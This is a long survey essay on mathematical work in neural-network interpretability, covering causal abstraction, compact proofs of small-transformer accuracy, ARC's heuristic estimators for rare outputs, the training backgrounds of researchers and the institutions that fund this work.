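Approximate abstractions are harder to compose because a later translation can enlarge a small error. Suppose the network's result translates to 0.49 where B gives 0.51, an error of 0.02. If the translation from B to A rounds to whole numbers, the two results become 0 and 1, and the error grows to 1. Errors therefore add up predictably only if we restrict the translations or define error with composition in mind. Category theorists have worked on this problem, for example in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) cites that paper and another category-theoretic paper on when two causal models are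 equivalent.

Category theory has more clearly helped with the definitions. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, a category-theoretic paper, gives the examples that separate strong from constructive abstraction. These examples can be stated without categories, but a common framework makes it easier to compare definitions and see where they differ. The gain so far seems to be mainly in organisation, since a researcher who tests a proposed algorithm with swaps would run the same experiment with or without category theory.

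### Levine's invitation to mathematicians

The section on logic in Levine's survey of September 2026 is instead about programs that can read each other's source code before playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. One program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It seems that two FairBots would wait for each other forever.

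Löb's theorem resolves this. It states that if arithmetic proves "if this sentence is provable, then it is true", then arithmetic proves the sentence itself. Take the sentence "both FairBots cooperate". Arithmetic can prove that if this sentence has a proof, each program will find the proof it needs and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, the sentence is therefore provable, so the two FairBots cooperate. Logicians study this kind of mathematical logic for its own sake, but it concerns how programs behave towards one another and doesn't help to explain what a network computes.

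The algebra section covers learned features, superposition, probes, steering and networks that learn the multiplication table of a group. It ends with three open problems.

One problem is to determine when a sparse autoencoder finds the true features. Each activation has the form y = Φx + ξ, where the columns of Φ are feature directions of length 1, x is a list of strengths that are mostly zero, and ξ is noise. Some features tend to occur together. The autoencoder estimates the directions by minimising the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the absolute strengths. A solution should state when every minimiser recovers the true directions, up to order and scale, and when a minimiser merges directions that occur together. These conditions should be in terms of the sparsity, the number of samples, the correlations between features and the coherence, which is the largest overlap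 between two directions.

Merging can happen because it can lower the penalty. Suppose two features with perpendicular directions always occur together, each with strength 1. Using both directions gives a penalty of 2. A single merged direction halfway between them rebuilds the activation just as well with a strength of √2, which gives a penalty of about 1.41.

Another problem concerns training networks whose features are easier to recover. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, with sparse and independent features, how small can the error be if the coherence must stay below a given limit? The answer should depend on that limit, the sparsity, and the numbers of features and neurons. As a start, Levine suggests proving or refuting that penalizing the average squared overlap between directions lowers the coherence of the best solution. This isn't obvious, because coherence depends only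 on the worst pair, and the average can fall while one pair still overlaps heavily. The penalty also falls if the network shortens its direction vectors, which leaves the angles unchanged.

The remaining problem uses representation theory, which studies ways to represent the elements of a group as matrices so that multiplying the matrices matches multiplying the elements. The irreducible representations are the building blocks of all the others. For addition modulo a prime, they correspond to the angles that the network in the opening section used, each turning at a different rate. The group of six rearrangements of three objects has three irreducible representations, of sizes 1, 1 and 2, and the squares of the sizes add up to 6.

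Networks trained on group multiplication use some of these building blocks, but which ones they use depends on the random starting weights. Levine considers a finite group and a network with one hidden layer of fixed width, Gaussian starting weights and a standard form of training that penalizes large weights. The problem is to find the probability that the trained network uses each possible selection of irreducible representations, as a function of the width and the strength of the penalty.

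Levine's MAIS (Math for AI Safety) repository gives the full context for these problems. It is a public collection of open problems, research agendas and unpublished manuscripts. At launch, it grouped the problems into eight agendas. Readers can submit solutions, corrections, new problems and new agendas.

### Advanced theorems and practice in proof

These projects differ in how much they need a mathematician's knowledge of advanced theorems and how much they need practice in writing proofs. The work on transformers and temporal logic depends heavily on knowing the theorems. Yang and colleagues obtained several of their results by carrying over what logicians had proved about temporal logic between 1968 and 2000, and someone unfamiliar with those theorems would not have known to look for them. Ibeling and Icard similarly relied on a 1988 method for solving polynomial inequalities. Garg and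 colleagues' limit on linear reading is an intermediate case, since it combines one specialised result, Alon's theorem, with linear algebra and counting.

Other work mainly requires care with definitions and proofs, as do most of causal abstraction, the theorem about nonlinear maps, and the results on finding circuits. Adolfi and colleagues write that they set out to apply existing mathematical tools rather than develop new ones, and that intricate proofs would be a drawback in this kind of study. A good computer science student could follow their argument about cliques. It was harder to decide which definitions of a circuit were worth proving theorems about.

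Levine's problems divide in the same way. Analysis and probability are enough to begin on the problems about sparse autoencoders and coherence. The problem about group multiplication requires representation theory, which algebraists know well, but also an understanding of how training leads to one solution rather than another, which standard algebra courses don't teach.

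## Can an explanation of a network be turned into a proof or an estimate?

The adding network from the earlier sections has one neuron that holds x + y, another that holds z, and an output that adds the two. Anyone who knows this can conclude that the network is right on all thousand inputs without running it. This suggests that we can judge an explanation without the interventions of causal abstraction, by asking how much of the network's behaviour it lets us work out and how much computation that saves. Researchers have tried this with proofs, which give a guaranteed minimum accuracy, and with estimates, which give a best guess.

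### Proving that a small transformer finds the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one attention layer and no layer of ordinary neurons. There are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, few enough to test them all, and the models were right on 99.92% of them on average.

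Gross and colleagues reverse-engineered one model and then confirmed that the others work in the same way. The model's attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and the model copies what it attends to. If the input contains 12, 38, 39 and 40, then 40 gets about 73% of the attention, 39 gets 21% and 38 gets 6%. The model outputs the number with the highest score, which is usually the largest number in the input.

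A proof of a lower bound on a model's accuracy has two parts. The first is an argument that a certain program, given the weights of any model with the same architecture, always outputs a lower bound on that model's accuracy. The second is the record of running the program on the particular model. The record is much longer than the argument, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

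The simplest program runs the model on every input. It gives the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion operations.

A shorter proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. In the input (12, 40, 7, 25), for example, 40 is the largest number and 25 the last. If the model is right when the only other number is 12, and also when it is 7, then it is right when both are present, because a mixture of the two can't do more harm than the worse one alone. The program therefore has to check only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are at most 64³, or 262,144, ways to choose these. The order of the numbers has little effect on the model's output, so the program assumes the least favourable order each time.

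Even shorter proofs avoid going through these combinations. Attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to, so the program can group all numbers well below the largest and assume that the most harmful one is present.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed, on average | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Check three numbers at a time | 2²⁵ | 95.31% | 2¹⁴ |
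| Group the small numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| The same, without the averaging trick described below | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |

The last column is their measure of how much a proof leaves unexplained. It is how many numbers one would still need to describe the model's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about the model's structure were exactly right. Without any explanation, one needs 2³⁰ numbers, a score for each of 64 possible outputs on each of 16.8 million inputs.

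Using the explanation first cuts the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The next cut is only sixteenfold and lowers the guarantee by another 25 points. Gross and colleagues tried 100 variants of the shortest type of proof. Several replaced more of the model with simple approximations and guaranteed between 28% and 68% accuracy, but for a model of this size their rounded operation counts were no lower.

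### How an explanation tightens a bound

The averaging trick shows how understanding a network helps. Suppose the correct answer's lead over its nearest rival is the sum of two parts that both depend on the same number y. The first part is 5 when y = 1 and 1 when y = 2. The second is within 0.1 of −4 when y = 1 and within 0.1 of 0 when y = 2, with the exact value depending on some other number. The lead is then never below 0.9, so the model is always right.

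A program that saves time by finding the worst case of each part separately gets 1 for the first and −4.1 for the second. The total is −3.1, so the program can't rule out a mistake. These worst cases can't both happen, because they occur at different values of y. If we know that the second part depends mainly on y, we can move its average for each y into the first part. The first part then becomes 1 in both cases, the remainder of the second part stays between −0.1 and 0.1, and the program gets the correct bound of 0.9. In the experiment, this method doubled the guaranteed accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

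Among proofs of the same length, those based on more faithful explanations also gave better bounds. Some of the proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of the number attended to. These proofs gave better bounds for models in which this was closer to true, though even in the clearest case the relationship explained only about 41% of the variation between models.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations from any source, because the bound measures accuracy and the proof's length measures simplicity. A wrong explanation can produce only a weak guarantee, not a false one, since the program's output is a valid lower bound for any weights. This is an advantage over the causal test, which a wrong explanation can pass. However, a strong bound shows only that an explanation is useful, not that it is the only one.

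### Why the guarantees weaken as networks grow

A proof has to allow for the worst case wherever the explanation is incomplete. Suppose an explanation leaves out 10,000 small effects, each of size 0.01 and as likely to help as to harm. They mostly cancel, so their total is typically about 1. If the correct answer leads by 5, the model is almost always right. But the proof must allow for all 10,000 pointing the wrong way, for a total of 100, so it can't guarantee the correct answer.

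Gross and colleagues ran into this even with one layer. A product of several matrices determines the attention. When they approximated each matrix separately, each error was small, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound useless. Multiplying the matrices out would have avoided this, but they were trying to avoid that computation. They suspect that there is often no short reason why random errors fail to build up from layer to layer.

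The method that worked best also scales poorly. It checks three numbers at a time, so the work grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. A vocabulary of 50,000 words would require about 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations, roughly as many as it took to run every input in the toy task. The theorem also needs a formal definition of a correct answer, and none exists for most of what a language model does.

Gross and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and that their proofs taught them nothing qualitatively new about the models. They propose replacing worst-case guarantees with guarantees about typical cases. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, had already begun to work on guarantees of this kind.

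### Presuming independence until there is a reason not to

ARC started from the way mathematicians guess at things they can't prove. Among the numbers up to N, about one in ln N is prime. To guess how often x and x + 2 are both prime, we can treat the two events as unrelated and multiply, which gives one in (ln N)². *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) states this as a general rule. If we know nothing about how two quantities are related, we presume that they are independent, and revise the estimate if we find a connection. The same reasoning gives the same estimate for x and x + 1, but that estimate drops to almost zero once we notice that one of the two numbers must be even.

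A small example shows how the revisions work. Let x, y and z be independent random signs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Let u be the larger of x and y, and v the larger of y and z. We want to know how often the product uv is positive.

Since u is −1 only when x and y are both −1, it is +1 three quarters of the time and its average is 0.5. The same holds for v. If we presume that u and v are independent, the average of their product is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The product is always +1 or −1, so we estimate that it is positive 62.5% of the time.

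Now suppose we notice that u and v both depend on y. When y is +1, both are +1 and their product is positive. When y is −1, u equals x and v equals z, so the product is positive half the time. The correct answer is therefore 75%. We can record this dependence as the covariance of u and v, which is the average of uv minus the product of the two averages, or 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25.

Next, let w be the larger of z and x, and consider the product uvw. The average of a product of three quantities is

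(product of the averages) + (each average × the covariance of the other two) + (a three-way term).

| What we take into account | Estimated average of uvw | Estimated share positive |
|---|---|---|
| Averages only | 0.125 | 56.25% |
| Averages and covariances | 0.125 + 3 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.5 | 75% |
| Averages, covariances and three-way term | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 50% |

Listing the eight combinations of x, y and z confirms that the last row is exact. The covariances of u, v and w are correct, yet using them moved the estimate further from the true value. Christiano and colleagues do not expect any method's estimates to improve with every valid argument. They add that someone who deliberately picks misleading arguments can usually push an estimate the wrong way.

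They ask for a general procedure of this kind, called a heuristic estimator. It takes a quantity and a set of arguments and always returns a best guess, whereas a proof checker returns nothing until it has a complete proof. They list properties it should have. For example, the estimate for a sum should be the sum of the estimates, and repeating an argument should not change the estimate. They knew of no estimator with all the listed properties, and their own best attempt sometimes gave probabilities below 0 or above 1. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, because it could have used the prediction to correct them.

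### Competing with random sampling

By 2025 ARC had chosen a more concrete target. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run the network on random inputs and take the mean. ARC's *Competing with sampling* conjectures that an estimator can do at least as well as sampling, with the same amount of computation, by analysing the network, if it is given a suitable explanation no longer than the network's own description. This conjecture is called the matching sampling principle. Because an explanation could simply contain the answer to a single question, the estimator has to answer a range of randomly chosen questions about the network.

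The estimator must also be "mechanistic", which ARC has not defined formally. Roughly, it may not rely on the assumption that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. In a 2026 account of the programme, an ARC researcher illustrates this with a function that is +1 for numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the rest. Suppose we want its average over the numbers up to 2³⁰, and we check 1,000 of them and find that 530 give +1 and 470 give −1. Sampling gives an average of 0.06. A mechanistic estimator treats the unchecked values as averaging zero, so it gives 60 ÷ 2³⁰, which is practically zero.

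The motivation is safety. If a model causes a catastrophe once in a billion uses, a million test runs will probably not contain one. But if a catastrophe requires three events that each happen once in a million uses, and we know from the model's structure that they are independent, then three million samples are enough to estimate each event's probability separately. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 10⁻¹⁸. Observing the combination directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples.

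ARC's main published result so far is *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), by Wu, Lecomte and colleagues. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is the plain kind of network described in the first section. The paper studies MLPs with n neurons in each layer, random weights and random inputs. Its method, cumulant propagation, generalises the table above. It starts with the cumulants of the inputs (their averages, covariances and higher-order terms) and calculates each layer's cumulants from the previous layer's, keeping terms up to a chosen order and dropping the rest. Dropping the three-way term caused a large error for u, v and w because we built them to be tightly linked. In a random network with 256 neurons per layer, the covariance between two neurons is typically on the order of 1/16, and the error from dropping terms shrinks as the layers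 get wider.

For a fixed number of layers and a small enough error, Wu and colleagues prove that their best version needs about n times fewer operations than sampling, up to constant factors. The proof assumes that the activation functions are polynomials, so it doesn't cover ReLU, but the experiments used ReLU. With 256 neurons per layer, they found:

| Hidden layers | Compared with sampling at the same cost |
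|---|---|
| 2 | Squared error about 1,000 times smaller |
| 4 | Squared error about 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | Starts to do worse once it tracks fourth-order terms |

They also estimated how often an output neuron exceeds a threshold. With the compute needed for 5,695 random samples, the method had a relative error under 30% for events that happen about once in 570,000 runs. Random sampling with the same compute would almost always give an estimate of zero.

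These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The current programs spend most of their running time on steps that make up a small fraction of the count, so the gain in time will be smaller than the gain in operations until someone writes better software. When Wu and colleagues used the estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, training worked but was slightly less efficient than with the ordinary method.

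ARC also reports competitive methods, in similarly controlled settings, for estimating how often a random logical formula is true and for several other problems about products of random functions. In 2026 ARC opened a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks. Nobody has a method like cumulant propagation for small language models. For these models, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) found that searching for inputs that produce the rare output worked better than extrapolating from the model's activations, though both beat plain sampling.

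### Trained models with fewer than 1,500 parameters

Training builds structure into weights, which can make the presumption of independence fail badly. In January 2026, ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, for studying this problem on a small scale. The best-studied models take a sequence of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

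| Parameters | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | State of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 99.99% | Full |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less full |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial |

The 10-parameter model compares its two inputs by computing a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with different coefficients in different regions of the plane. In four regions, the coefficients always give the right answer. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,048, which slightly tilts the boundary between the two answers. ARC used the angle of the tilt to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

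ARC's stricter test, surprise accounting, adds up in bits every coincidence noted in the explanation, plus whatever remains surprising afterwards. For this model, the signs and sizes of the weights contribute 14 bits, comparing the coefficients in four regions contributes 4, and the near-equality in the other two contributes about 22, for a total of about 40. An explanation is complete if its total is no more than the amount of selection, in bits, that training applied to the weights. ARC thinks this explanation plausibly meets that standard.

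Checking regions one at a time fails for the 432-parameter model, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. ARC found that some of the model's neurons hold the largest number seen so far with one position left out. For the sequence 3, 9, 7, leaving out each position in turn gives maxima of 9, 7 and 9, and the smallest of these is the second-largest number in the sequence. ARC used this principle to build a larger model by hand, which reaches 99% accuracy. But 11 of the trained model's 16 neurons remain mostly unexplained, and nobody has turned the partial explanation into a good estimate of the trained model's 95.3% accuracy.

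ARC has therefore challenged entrants to estimate this model's accuracy without sampling, but as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. To rule out lucky guesses, an entrant has to succeed on average over many slightly altered copies of the model. ARC says that success would be a major breakthrough. Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, still described the target as surprisingly difficult in *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk in August 2026. By comparison, the networks in Wu and colleagues' experiments have hundreds of thousands of weights but are untrained.

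### What an estimate is worth without a guarantee

Unlike a proof that a model is at least 70% accurate, an estimate of its accuracy can turn out to be wrong, and nothing in the estimate shows how wrong it might be. The estimate of 62.5% for uv looked as reasonable as the correct one until someone noticed the shared y. This is a serious weakness for safety, where a tester would be afraid of just such a hidden connection between parts of a model.

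ARC replies that a wrong estimate must have a reason, a claim it calls the no-coincidence principle. If a network behaves very differently from what the presumption of independence predicts, some structure explains the difference, and once someone points it out, the estimator can take it into account. This is a conjecture, and it doesn't imply that anyone will find the structure. Wu and colleagues call a related conjecture bold because it would mean one could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

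Finding the structure in finished weights may also be hopeless in the worst case. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code beyond what it does. If a model's weights could be scrambled like this, inspecting them would be useless. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record each piece of structure as it forms. An ARC researcher admits that they don't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

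The comparison with sampling answers part of the objection. Sampling gives guarantees only about events common enough to appear in the sample. For rare disasters neither method offers certainty, and a good estimate may be more useful than a sample in which the disaster never appears. Researchers can also measure an estimator's accuracy on many networks whose true averages they know, as Wu and colleagues did with 17 billion samples per network. This is sound evidence about random networks, but a model trained to pass tests may differ from them in ways that make the estimator less accurate.

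Even a successful estimator might not make networks easier for people to understand. ARC expects that an explanation could be as large as the network and just as unreadable, because an algorithm will use it and no person needs to read it. In *AlgZoo*, ARC describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic but "perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

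## What were the authors of this work trained in?

The theories in the earlier sections use everything from first-year linear algebra to graduate logic, but the mathematics in a paper doesn't show what its authors studied. A small count so far covers the doctorates of six of the eleven authors on the main paper about causal abstraction, and one of the six is in mathematics. The count doesn't yet include degrees for the papers on superposition and the geometry of features, so it can't give the share of the field's researchers who have doctorates in mathematics.

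### How the count works

The count covers seven papers by 30 people, none of whom wrote more than one of them. The paper by Geiger and colleagues represents causal abstraction. The superposition papers are by Hänni and colleagues, Adler and Shavit, and Bhagat and colleagues, who re-examined the toy model that seemed to compute in superposition. The geometry papers are by Park, Choe and Veitch, by Garg and colleagues on how many features a layer can store, and by Yao and colleagues on group actions.

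The count excludes the papers by Sutter and colleagues and by Méloux and colleagues, which showed how easily a wrong explanation can pass the causal test. It therefore includes only one paper on causal abstraction.

Each author is listed under the field of their highest degree, finished or in progress, according to a thesis, a university page or the author's own site. The possible fields are logic, pure mathematics, theoretical computer science, statistics, physics, machine learning or other computer science, and philosophy or linguistics.

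| Strand | Papers | Authors | Pure mathematics | Theoretical computer science | Other computer science | Philosophy or linguistics | Not checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal abstraction | 1 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Superposition | 3 | 10 | – | – | – | – | 10 |
| Geometry of features | 3 | 9 | – | – | – | – | 9 |
| **All** | **7** | **30** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** | **24** |
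| **Share of authors** | | | **3%** | **3%** | **3%** | **10%** | **80%** |

None of the six known doctorates is in logic, statistics or physics. "Not checked" means that the count includes no search for that person's degree, not that a search found nothing. The share of mathematically trained authors is 1 in 30 (3%) if none of the 24 unchecked authors has that training, and 25 in 30 (83%) if all of them do. For the causal abstraction paper alone, the range is 9% to 55%.

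### The six doctorates

| Author | Doctorate | Subject of the thesis, where known |
|---|---|---|
| Noah Goodman | Mathematics, Texas at Austin, 2003 | Contact structures, a topic in geometry |
| Thomas Icard | Philosophy, Stanford, 2013 | Inference and action |
| Duligur Ibeling | Computer science, Stanford, 2024 | Logics for causal and probabilistic claims |
| Atticus Geiger | Linguistics, Stanford, 2023 | |
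| Christopher Potts | Linguistics, UC Santa Cruz, 2003 | Conventional implicatures, a kind of implied meaning |
| Zhengxuan Wu | Computer science, Stanford, 2026 | |

Goodman is the only one of the six who meets the definition of "mathematically trained" used here. His first degrees were in mathematics and physics and his doctorate was in mathematics, according to Stanford University's page *Noah Goodman*. He finished the doctorate in 2003 and moved into cognitive science at MIT in 2005, first as a postdoctoral researcher, according to *Noah Goodman*, a biography published by the AI safety organisation LawZero. He is now a professor of psychology and computer science.

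The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Noah Daniel Goodman* lists his thesis as "Contact Structures and Open Books". In three dimensions, a contact structure attaches a plane to every point of a space, and the planes twist so that no surface, however small, can lie flat against them everywhere. An open book cuts a space into surfaces that all meet along a common edge, like pages at a spine. The theory of causal abstraction uses neither idea, so Goodman didn't draw on the subject of his doctorate for this paper. He may well have brought the habit of stating definitions exactly and checking proofs, but we can't tell from his degree how much of that he did here.

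Icard's case is harder to classify. Before his doctorate he took a master's degree in logic at the University of Amsterdam, and the thesis he wrote for it, Icard (2008), *Models of the Polymodal Provability Logic*, is mathematical logic by any standard. Provability logic adds a symbol □ to ordinary logic and reads □A as "A is provable". Its central axiom is

□(□A → A) → □A,

which is Löb's theorem, the result that lets two FairBots cooperate. The version Icard studied has a whole series of such symbols, for stronger and stronger notions of provability, and logicians use it to measure the strength of systems of axioms.

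He then moved to Stanford for a doctorate in philosophy. The logician Johan van Benthem advised his thesis, *The Algorithmic Mind: A Study of Inference in Action* (Icard, 2014). Goodman was one of its readers, more than a decade before he and Icard co-authored the causal abstraction paper. Icard is now a professor of philosophy. In 2025–26 he taught courses in mathematical logic, metalogic (the study of what logical systems can prove) and mechanistic interpretability, according to Stanford University's *Thomas Icard*. According to his own Stanford University page, he is spending 2026–27 doing full-time interpretability research at the company Goodfire.

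Ibeling took the opposite route, writing a logician's thesis in the computer science department of Stanford's engineering school. *Probabilistic causal logics* (Ibeling, 2024) covers the axioms, expressive power and complexity of languages for causal claims, the work with Icard described in the section on logic. Its topic places it under theoretical computer science in the count, but it could reasonably count as logic. Icard co-supervised the thesis and has since sponsored Ibeling as a postdoctoral researcher.

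Geiger's own site, *Atticus Geiger*, lists a doctorate in linguistics, a master's degree in computer science and a first degree in symbolic systems, Stanford's programme on minds, language and computation. It dates the doctorate to 2023, while Icard's page gives 2024. Zhengxuan Wu finished a doctorate in computer science in 2026 with Potts as main adviser, according to Stanford University's *Christopher Potts +> Group*.

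Potts received his doctorate from Santa Cruz in 2003 and then held posts at UMass Amherst and Stanford. He was a professor of linguistics at Stanford when UCSC (2015) announced a talk by him. The announcement doesn't name the field of his doctorate, so for the count I inferred linguistics from his thesis and career.

### Where to draw the line

The share of mathematically trained people among the six depends on what we accept as training in logic.

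| Who counts | Authors | Share of the six |
|---|---|---|
| Holders of a doctorate in pure mathematics or logic | Goodman | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| The same, plus holders of a master's degree in logic | Goodman, Icard | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| The same, plus anyone whose doctoral thesis is about logical systems | Goodman, Icard, Ibeling | 3 of 6 (50%) |

The strict rule counts only people with a mathematics doctorate, so it is the right one for judging whether that degree leads to this work. But it understates how much logic the authors know, because logicians often study in other departments. Icard's page lists eight recent or current doctoral students in philosophy, symbolic systems, law, computer science and linguistics, and none in mathematics.

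Going further than the third row would make the category meaningless. Potts's thesis, "The logic of conventional implicatures", is about a feature of English and other human languages, though linguists who study meaning do borrow formal languages from logic. A conventional implicature is something a word suggests without being part of the main claim, as "poor but honest" suggests that poor people tend not to be honest. "Interpretability" is equally misleading as a search term. Icard has a 2012 article on "interpretability logics", where the word refers to translating one formal theory into another and is unrelated to neural networks.

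### Why the other degrees can't be guessed

Guessing the remaining authors' training from their papers could give badly wrong answers, as the six known cases show.

Current jobs are a poor guide to what people trained in. If we sorted people by their current departments, Goodman would go under psychology or computer science, Icard under philosophy, and no one under mathematics. The other papers often don't name a department. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng list only "Cornell University", Hänni lists Cadenza Labs and Caltech, and Yao and Molas-Medina describe themselves as independent. Adler and Shavit list MIT's computer science laboratory, where they work, but they may have studied something else.

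A paper's techniques are also a poor guide to its authors' training, because students of several subjects learn most of them. A reader going by technique would wrongly guess that Ibeling's doctorate was in logic, and would not guess that Goodman's was in geometry.

The Mathematics Genealogy Project, an online database of doctorates and their advisers, also covers other fields, but unevenly. It has entries for both Potts and Geiger, whose doctorates are in linguistics, so an entry isn't evidence of a mathematics degree. Its page *Christopher Gerards Potts* lists two students, whereas his group's page names more than ten people whose main adviser he was, so a missing entry means little, at least outside mathematics.

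### How far the six can stand for the rest

The six are not independent examples, since four received their doctorates from Stanford and the other two are professors there. Potts was Geiger's main adviser, and Icard co-chaired the committee. Icard also co-supervised Ibeling, and Potts supervised Wu. The count therefore mostly reflects one circle of colleagues, in which philosophy and linguistics are unusually prominent. A group of complexity theorists at MIT or statisticians elsewhere could have entirely different training.

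Even a random sample of six people would be too small to estimate the share of mathematicians in a large field with any precision. If one of the six were a mathematician, the 95% confidence interval for that share would run from under 1% to 64%.

The choice of papers also affects these counts. Theoretical work on interpretability often cites all seven, but the selection leaves out the papers that rely most on logic, such as those that match a kind of transformer with temporal logic or prove completeness for causal languages. Including them would probably raise the number of logicians. The selection also leaves out the experimental papers that make up most of mechanistic interpretability, and adding those would probably lower the share of mathematicians. The right selection depends on whether the question is about these theories or the whole field.

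Counting authors also gives every name equal weight. One mathematician is 9% of an eleven-author paper and half of a two-author paper, though both might have done the same amount of mathematics. Geiger and colleagues name Geiger, whose doctorate is in linguistics, and Icard, whose doctorate is in philosophy, as the corresponding authors, but a reader can't tell from an author list who found the theorems.

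A survey of interpretability researchers would avoid some of these problems if it reached enough people and asked for the subject of each person's doctorate, not only their department or current job. The count has not yet been compared with any such survey. Without that comparison, the most useful next step is to look up the 24 unchecked authors. If nine of them turned out to be mathematicians or logicians, the share would be a third.

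## Who pays mathematicians to do this work, and how many?

Few employers look for training in mathematics or logic when they hire people to develop these theories. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit that tries to estimate a network's behaviour from its weights, looks for people with strong mathematics and has eight employees. Icard, who has a master's degree in logic, is spending 2026–27 at the company Goodfire. Together, ARC and Icard account for nine full-time posts. A new institute plans to bring up to 30 mathematics professors into AI safety from January 2027, but interpretability is only one part of that subject.

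A useful count has to separate work on explaining neural networks from other mathematical work on AI safety, such as proving that software is correct. It also has to separate long-term jobs from visits, fellowships and grants, because a mathematician who gives up a university post needs a lasting salary.

### The Alignment Research Center

The figure of eight employees comes from a New York Times article, which Antena 3 retold in Romanian as *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa*. The article follows one of the eight, Mike Winer, a 30-year-old who gave up a promising career in physics to join ARC in Berkeley, California, in 2024. In early 2023, he was about to start a job among the string theorists at the Institute for Advanced Study in New Jersey when he read about a new chatbot and became convinced that AI would soon overtake him. After a few unhappy months,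 he called a childhood friend who worked at ARC.

Winer's background is in statistical physics, according to *Michael Winer (Mike Winer)*, a profile published by MATS, a research fellowship programme. Physicists are counted separately here, so at most seven of ARC's eight employees are trained in mathematics. The number is lower if any of those seven trained in computer science or don't do research.

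The count includes ARC because it also tries to work out mathematically what a trained network does. Its estimates are not part of causal abstraction, the theory of superposition or the geometry of features. If we defined the subject more strictly, as just those three strands, only Icard's post would remain.

ARC's staff think the work is unlikely to succeed. Winer told a group of visiting mathematicians that he sees about a 1% chance that ARC will help to prevent a catastrophe, and argued that this is enough to make the work worth doing. One visitor, a postdoctoral researcher in statistics, was unsure whether to start a university job that could become permanent, because AI is changing mathematics so quickly.

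### The Mathematical AI Safety Institute

Jacob Tsimerman, a professor at the University of Toronto, has by far the largest plan to employ mathematicians. In July 2026 he was one of four winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. He took leave from Toronto to work on AI safety at OpenAI (Hemmadi, 2026, *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*). By September he had instead founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) with Andrew Critch, of the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at the University of California, Berkeley.

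The institute's first ten million dollars came from Coefficient Giving, the American funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Jackson reports in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*, an interview with Tsimerman, that MAISI is hiring dozens of theorists from mathematics, computer science, physics and other fields, and is still looking for more funders. Hemmadi describes a plan to bring up to 30 mathematics faculty to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to learn from and work with the people who build the most advanced models. These may be the same people, in which case most of the posts will last a few months.

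The count depends heavily on whether the 30 mathematicians are visitors or permanent staff. If a semester lasts four months, 30 visitors do ten person-years of work. If each person costs $250,000 a year, including an office and travel, $10 million would pay for four such semesters, or for a permanent staff of 30 for about sixteen months. The initial grant is enough to test the idea, but MAISI will need other funders before it can offer 30 mathematicians a career.

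It is also unclear how many of them would work on interpretability. In Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, Tsimerman asks how one can look at the numbers inside a neural network and "try to extract what it's learned". That is the central question of mechanistic interpretability, so the institute will probably work on it. But he raised it while explaining why AI safety is hard, and he didn't say how many posts there would be. Hemmadi describes the institute's aim more broadly, as developing precise methods for measuring the risks of AI and encouraging ways to address them. That aim would include ARC's attempts to estimate the probability of rare disasters, but also work that doesn't involve examining the inside of a network.

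MAISI will run like a university mathematics department, with seminars, working groups and guest lectures. Tsimerman wants to teach newcomers the existing theories quickly, so they will spend part of the first semester, which starts in January 2027, learning the subject. When peer review would take too long, researchers will publish in lecture notes or blog posts. This may be harder for recent graduates than for professors with permanent posts, since universities usually expect peer-reviewed papers from job applicants.

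### Fellowships and short programmes

MATS, the fellowship programme that published Winer's profile, trains new AI safety researchers for ten weeks in Berkeley. Its fellows are not employees, so they aren't counted here, but its theory track's requirements indicate what mentors in this area want. Applicants need "serious mathematical maturity", fluency in formal reasoning (for example with proofs, probability, type theory or dynamical systems), and the ability to work independently and write clearly about abstract ideas.

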